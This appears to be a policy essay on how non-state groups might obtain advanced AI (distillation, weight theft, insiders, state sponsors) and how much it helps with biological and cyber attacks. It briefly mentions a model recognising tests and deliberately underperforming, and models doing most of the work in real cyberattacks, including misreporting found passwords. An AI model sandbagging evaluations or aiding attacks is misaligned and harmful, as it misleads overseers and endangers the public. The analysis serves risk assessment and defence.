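Anthropic says that since February 2026, seven Chinese AI companies have used Claude's answers without permission to train their own models. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April.

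Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, but it is also best placed to see the traffic to its own models. None of the distillation campaigns it describes involved terrorists or ordinary criminals.

Computing power would not be the main obstacle for them. Suppose that a group collected as many exchanges as Xiaomi, averaging 2,000 tokens each, or 800 million tokens in all. Training an existing model with 70 billion weights on them would take:

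6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations

Eight H100s could do that much arithmetic in about 30 hours. It would be harder to collect hundreds of thousands of useful answers without losing the accounts, and then to train a better model on them. Unless it badly needed a private copy, a group with those skills would find it easier to use the original model through the same accounts.

Non-state actors are more likely to benefit from distillation done by others. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to it. If a company then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download them. Moonshot, one of the seven companies, publishes weights, though Anthropic does not say how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude.

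Preventing distillation is mostly up to developers, who look for suspicious patterns of requests and hide or summarise a model's internal reasoning. The diffusion rule's control on model weights addressed distillation, but BIS has since repealed the rule.

### Stealing the weights

A group that stole a closed model's weights could use the model without the developer's monitoring. The group would still need hardware on the same scale as for a large open-weight model, since frontier weights can fill terabytes.

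The usual framework for judging this risk comes from RAND (2024). RAND interviewed more than 30 experts in AI and security and identified 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
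|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud security, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
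| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

Hendrycks and colleagues want security that stops terrorists and disloyal insiders, which is roughly security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale. Stopping North Korea's hackers would probably require SL4. RAND cites an old estimate that North Korea was spending $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

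The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, but they disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND also warns that its scores for how feasible each kind of attack is apply to a single operation. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

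1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, notes that the companies' levels are not publicly stated. Anthropic gave a partial answer in May 2025, when it adopted protections meant to stop most non-state attackers, including terrorist groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states. These protections cover much, but not all, of SL3. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first attempt to specify it in detail.

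A Russian-speaking extortionist broke into an AI supplier's testing system, took its API keys, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic says he wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude and tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. He was trying to use the model, which is easier than stealing its weights, but the case shows that suppliers and outside testers can be targets as well as developers.

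### Help from an insider

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND's second security level does not protect against them. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

To obtain a model through an insider, a terrorist group would need a sympathiser in the right job, or enough money or leverage to recruit someone. The insider could work for the developer, or for a customer or research group with access to the model. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Neither leak is known to have involved terrorists, but once the files were public,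 anyone could download them, including terrorists.

The main defences are vetting staff, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive access, and letting employees use a model only through software that makes the model hard to copy. These would do less to protect research secrets, since some can leak in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. But a terrorist group would usually want the finished weights, because research secrets are mainly useful to a company or state that can train its own models.

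### Supply by a state sponsor

A government could give model weights, servers or trained engineers to a non-state group, or let the group use a model on government machines. The group would mainly need the government's trust, and would need little money or skill of its own.

Iran has supplied missiles and drones to the Houthis and Hezbollah, and a government might plausibly supply AI too, but there is no well-documented public case of one giving a terrorist group a frontier model. Anthropic does not identify a sponsor behind the engineers in Yemen, who were using a commercial service. Groups can also get expert help from one another without a government. Islamic State, for example, reportedly trained Boko Haram commanders.

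A sponsor has some reason to be careful about giving a group model weights, because the group could copy them, pass them on or eventually use them against the sponsor. Letting the group use a model remotely would avoid those risks but make it easier to hold the sponsor responsible. Good open-weight models are available free, so a sponsor may help the group more by providing servers and engineers than by providing weights.

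Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers the risk that AI will help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution would still not cover AI's help with most cyberattacks. Sanctions and the threat of retaliation apply more broadly, but only if someone can prove who supplied the model.

### Which of these routes do chip controls affect?

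| Route | What the group needs | Evidence of non-state use | Main control | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight download | A desktop for small models, several servers for the largest | Little public evidence of terrorists using private copies | Testing or restricting models before release | Small |
| Commercial service | Up to a few hundred dollars, little skill | Strong, for both terrorists and criminals | Customer checks, monitoring, bans | None |
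| Rented compute | Perhaps thousands of dollars a week, an engineer | One apparent freelance team training a small model | Customer checks by data centres | Small, because thresholds are high |
| Distillation | Many accounts, an existing model, expert skill | Chinese companies, no known terrorists | Detection by developers | Very small |
| Theft of weights | Skilled hackers, then servers | A failed criminal attempt to reach an unreleased model | Security at SL3 or above | Only on the hardware needed afterwards |
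| Insider | A recruit with access, then servers | Leaks, but none tied to terrorists | Vetting and limits on access | Only on the hardware needed afterwards |
| State sponsor | A willing government | No well-documented case | Resolution 1540, sanctions, deterrence | Some, if the sponsor is short of chips |

Chip controls do not directly affect the route terrorists are known to use most. A Boko Haram member with a ChatGPT account is using chips that OpenAI's suppliers bought lawfully. The controls could matter more if developers became much better at excluding dangerous users, who would then have to run models themselves. Even then, a group would need a few servers at most, and it could buy or rent them in a country where the purchase needs no licence.

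The strongest effect of American chip controls may be indirect. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the controls limit how much compute those companies have for training. If the controls slow Moonshot or Alibaba, they also delay the models that anyone, including terrorists, can download. But distillation makes up for some of the missing compute, and the controls don't slow Amazon, which can buy as many chips as it likes and has just released the weights of Ergo.

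## How much would advanced AI help a terrorist group?

A terrorist group already has search engines, textbooks and perhaps a member with a science degree. The relevant measure of an advanced model's help is therefore uplift, or how much the model raises the group's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. For biological weapons, the best studies find large uplift on written tasks and modest, uncertain uplift in the laboratory, but they tested models that are now more than a year old. AI already does much of the work in some real cyberattacks, though mostly for criminals and governments.

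### How researchers measure uplift

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is a trial in which some people have AI and the internet and others have only the internet. Researchers can report the result as a ratio or as a difference. If 69% of people succeed with AI and 55% without it, the ratio is about 1.25 and the difference is 14 percentage points. Ratios can sound alarming when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 is a fourfold increase, but almost everyone still fails.

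Developers often give a model a written exam instead and compare its score with those of experts. On one set of virology questions, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The score measures the model's knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask it or notice when it is wrong, and someone with the right answer can fail at the laboratory bench.

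Early trials found that AI helped little. In 2024 RAND asked teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, and teams with a chatbot produced plans about as viable as those of teams without one. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students that year and found small gains that could have been due to chance. The main concern at the time was that AI would save people research time. In its report on GPT-4, quoted by Pan and Cheng, OpenAI named the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" as a key risk.

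### Biology on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of written and computer problems relevant to biological weapons. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

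The effect is too large to be explained by chance, but the study has weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores probably understate what they could do.

Models on their own often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have. Almost 90% of the novices reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, so safeguards did not hinder them much.

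### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance, using a harmless virus, on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

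The trial's main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

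Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap that would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked in the later tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The most likely interpretation is still that AI helped modestly, and the data are hard to reconcile with a very large effect.

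Biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. They overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help. A smaller trial of ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a benefit too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

### Why the paper and laboratory results differ

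Both large studies used models of the same generation, so better AI cannot explain why one found a fourfold effect and the other almost none. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In the laboratory, models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

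The trial may understate what a determined group could do. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A terrorist group could practise for longer, work as a team and recruit someone with relevant training. But Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

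The models tested are also out of date. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and METR recommends new trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for an AI company, but finding people able to run one is harder than paying for it. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of late 2026, and none has measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

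### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of information

Sceptics argue that a lack of materials, practical skill and competent organisation holds terrorists back more than a lack of information does. Their best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a sect with thousands of members, a great deal of money and several scientists with graduate training. It spent years working on biological weapons and released them more than once, but is not known to have killed anyone with them.

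Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made nerve agent, but the factory meant to produce it by the tonne never worked properly. The sect's attack in Tokyo in March 1995 killed 14 people, one of whom died 25 years later, and injured thousands. A month after the attack, a conventional truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168. Richard Danzig and colleagues studied the sect for CNAS in 2011, drawing on interviews with former members. They attributed much of its failure with biological weapons to a lack of hands-on knowledge, and found that its rigid hierarchy made it worse at judging its own progress.

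A patient adviser might have helped with some of Aum's difficulties. Its scientists worked in secret, so they could not easily ask outside specialists why something had failed. A current model can look at a photograph of an experiment and suggest what went wrong, so the distinction between information and practical skill is less sharp than it was in 1995. The rocket engineers in northern Yemen asked Claude for this kind of help after their test. In Active Site's trial, such coaching helped only modestly. Newer models are probably better at it, though nobody has published a good measurement of how much better. Models cannot make suppliers less suspicious or a cult leader more willing to hear bad news.

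Another reply to the sceptics is that one success may be enough. Suppose that ten groups attempt a biological attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, but they show how uplift affects the chance that at least one group succeeds:

- without AI: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- with 1.4-fold uplift: 1 − 0.986¹⁰ ≈ 13%
- with fivefold uplift: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

AI could also raise the risk by encouraging more groups to try. If it gave nobody real help but led twenty groups to try instead of ten, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise to about 18%, higher than if ten groups tried with 1.4-fold uplift. Trials of novices cannot measure this effect.

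The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked what a more worrying trial would mean. Forecasters thought that if a repeat of the study found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They evidently think that much of the risk does not depend on novices' laboratory skills. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk and AI made only them five times as dangerous, the total would double:

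0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2

### Known and novel weapons

The main public evidence on the newest models comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

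Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so later judgments are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

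It did so again for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which experts spent up to 16 hours on one of two difficult scientific scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents closely, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but objects that the company has not made clear what score would cross it.

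These results suggest that current models can save experts a great deal of time on novel problems without replacing their judgement. That matters most to a state programme or a very capable group. A typical terrorist group would be more likely to attempt a known weapon, and Anthropic already considers its models capable of meaningful help with those. This judgement concerns what could happen and is partly precautionary, and it does not contradict the laboratory trial of weaker models.

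Other developers use similar thresholds. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its strongest models as "High" risk in biology, a level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. In November 2025 Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the company's threshold for serious uplift. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers whether a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would lead any developer to underestimate the risk.

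Anthropic responded to its findings by offering the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the first public version came less than three months after Anthropic judged no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

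The safeguards also hindered legitimate biology. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A filter that blocks fewer harmless questions is easier to keep in place, but outsiders can't easily check whether it also lets through more of the dangerous ones.

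### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires no laboratory work, so an AI model can carry out much of it directly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. Three months later it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

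Such cases prove that attackers use AI, but they are a poor measure of how much it helps them because there is no comparison group. The Chinese hackers could have attacked many of the same targets without Claude, though probably more slowly. The lone criminal may have gained more, since 17 victims would normally be a lot of work for one person.

Models have become much better at hacking since then. OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cyber risk. In 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a model in development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on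 well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on one test of exploiting software flaws and 42.4% on another, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

A small group without skilled hackers therefore stands to gain more from AI in cyberattacks than in biology, provided it can get past the safeguards. It is less clear that this would help terrorists kill people. Most of the known attackers wanted money or secrets. To cause deaths, a cyberattack usually has to disrupt something physical, such as a hospital or a water supply, where staff may be able to switch to backups or manual control. A group could still use ransom payments to fund conventional attacks.

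OpenAI released Astra with tighter restrictions than its predecessors, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Android Central reports that users could have Astra review code for weaknesses at launch but not write attacks, and that OpenAI planned to give vetted users more freedom later. Google went further in October by making Gemini 4 Carbon available first to cyber defenders, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

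## How long can a dangerous capability be withheld, and what can be done with the time?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now let vetted defenders do more with their strongest hacking models than the public can. Such limits work only until somebody releases a comparable model without them. Toner's 2025 reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is based on this problem. She agrees with them that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that some terrorists would try. But she thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

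### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while training a model as good as last year's best gets cheaper. Toner therefore distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability.

States compete over who has the most capable AI. American officials care whether Chinese models are better or worse than American ones, so a Chinese developer that can only match last year's best model is still behind, however capable that model is.

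The danger of misuse depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability, so a model that can help someone make a known pathogen stays dangerous after better ones appear. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would intrude on more people and catch a smaller share of the bomb-makers.

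By the same reasoning, she thinks chip export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build a frontier cluster.

### How fast does the cost fall?

Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to build today. If the cost falls threefold a year, after four years it will be:

$100 million ÷ 3⁴ ≈ $1.2 million

If it falls tenfold a year, it will reach a similar level in half the time:

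$100 million ÷ 10² = $1 million

Researchers disagree widely about the actual rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates near the bottom of the range. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold, but they studied the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement among the three is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

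Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the fall might be 60-fold, counting only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Commenters objected that 60-fold was too high, though one also thought threefold was too low.

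| Yearly fall in cost | $100 million capability after two years | After four years | Time for a developer with a tenth of the compute to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $11 million | $1.2 million | 25 months |
| 10-fold | $1 million | $10,000 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | $28,000 | $8 | 7 months |

The $8 figure is absurd, so a 60-fold rate can't last long, even if it correctly describes some recent models. The last column shows how long chip controls might delay a developer. If the controls cut a developer's compute to a tenth, better methods would take about two years to make up the difference at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

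Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold annual fall in the compute required, this reduces the cost of a given capability about 4.5-fold a year (3 × 1.49), so the $100 million capability would cost about $250,000 after four years. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have become cheaper.

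Falling costs help terrorist groups mainly by letting more companies and universities build a model with the dangerous capability. If any one of them publishes its model's weights, terrorists can get the model without building it themselves.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A group that plans to download a model has to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found a lag of four months for the first months of 2026. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. The private results may be a better guide to unfamiliar tasks, because developers can tune a model for a test they have seen.

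Several groups have measured the lag in hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that it performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a closed model from February. In October, Epoch AI put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at 6–7 months. These figures don't make clear whether the gap is closing, but all of them are under a year.

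AISI cautions that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. AISI's simulated networks also lack the active defenders an attacker would face in a well-run company.

Small models catch up quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Z.ai has since released the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the weights fit on a single eight-chip server with room to spare.

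Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. An attacker with many targets benefits from the lower price even if the cheaper model is no more skilled.

No comparable measurement exists for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. OpenAI began rating its strongest models "High" risk in biology in July 2025. If open models lag by 4 to 10 months in biology as well, they reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026. This rough estimate could easily be too early, because OpenAI's decision was partly precautionary, but the time to prepare for known pathogens may already have run out.

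### What could fill an adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. Society can use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier, for example through uplift trials.

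Her biological suggestions include four kinds of preparation, which she offers as a sketch by a non-specialist:

- **Screening DNA orders.** A company that makes DNA compares each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, suggests building an AI model into the process that would also notice unusual combinations.
- **Disease surveillance.** Earlier detection of an outbreak gives health services more time to isolate cases and start producing treatments.
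- **Vaccines and drugs.** Toner favours ones that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can expand production quickly.
- **Protective equipment.** Governments can stockpile masks and suits without knowing which pathogen they will face.

All four work regardless of where the attacker got the model, and most of them also help against natural outbreaks. They differ in how well they suit a buffer of a few months. A government can buy masks in that time. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. One company can start screening quickly, but screening needs nearly every supplier to take part, because a buyer can go to one that doesn't screen.

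For cyber defence, Toner wants governments to help critical infrastructure operators rework their security, to encourage developers to build new frontier capabilities into defensive software, and to plan for recovery after a major attack. Nouri gives the example of a model trained on a power grid's normal readings that could flag abnormal voltages before they damage equipment. He also cites the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws automatically.

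### What early access for defenders has achieved

The largest attempt to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic predicted at the launch that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. In June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

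The model found flaws very quickly. In the first month, partners found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By the end of July they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

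Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned many of these projects itself and keeps a public count, with figures for May (quoted in Openwall, 2026) and November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
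| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched has doubled, but the backlog has tripled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Critics think even this overstates the project's success. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, with 15 of those fixes made since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the discrepancy to Anthropic's records, which label 217 flaws "fixed" but include 629 for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. Outside firms had also checked only about 6,400 of the 37,966 findings. Dividing 217 by the full total therefore makes the record look much worse than it is. Neither count includes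 repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products.

Those private repairs may be the project's main achievement, but outsiders can't confirm them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has answered calls for details by saying that publishing them before users install the repairs would help attackers. This is a good reason for delay, but it leaves Anthropic as the main source on its own success.

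VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the figure would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger, because the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

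A repair protects only people who have installed it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic has reported similar results with its own models on repairs for Firefox and Windows. The software blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that deploying the repairs is now the hard part.

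Z.ai chose a much shorter delay. In August it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so the delay was long enough to fix a few urgent problems but not a backlog of thousands.

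Closed developers can keep some control for longer. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access with fewer safeguards. In one test, its Opus 5.5 model refused all 50 hacking tasks for an ordinary user and 46 for someone with the most basic defensive access. For an approved "red team", whose job is to attack a client's systems with permission, it refused none and completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that level, protection depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic checks who its customers are.

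### What extraordinary intervention would cost

A government that wanted more than a few months would need stronger powers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examine what those powers would cost in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it:

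- restricts people because of expected harm, especially when less restrictive measures are available
- burdens those who build a tool instead of those who misuse it
- bypasses the normal legislative process, for example through emergency powers.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest intervention, but think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. To do that, officials would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, which would require lasting authority over what companies and researchers may publish. The demands would grow as AI improved, and then extend to the next powerful technology. They ask advocates to say in advance where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, since their proposed ban covers only models with an expert virologist's skills.

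Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle, because a country that relied on one chokepoint would be badly exposed if a new method suddenly made models cheaper to train. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Their main precedent is software security, where free automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have used them to make software safer. The transition was rough, and they concede that teenagers could once take down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

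The line between resilience and restriction is less clear than the essay suggests. A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders would also burden firms that have harmed nobody, to prevent an attack that has not happened. It would still affect far fewer people than requiring a licence for every capable model.

In May 2026 the Trump administration proposed mandatory government vetting of new models before release, modelled on drug approval, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a White House framework for reviewing cyber risk is voluntary and reportedly omits open-weight models. Nobody can recall those models once they are released, so the framework covers only models whose developers can still restrict them.

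Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, legislatures and local bodies to act together, whereas a president can give orders to a few companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that trying to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from upgrading vulnerable systems. But the two policies do not have to compete, because restricting the release of weights costs a government little money, and each month of delay gives hospitals, for example, more time to replace old software.

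### When preparation is too slow

Many defenders cannot adapt in six months. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, who says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Both may be right, because a technology company can deploy a new defence much faster than a rural hospital with two IT staff.

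Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. The buffer could be too short, or a new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". A longer delay would be most valuable under those conditions, but the cost of reaching a given capability would probably also fall fastest then.

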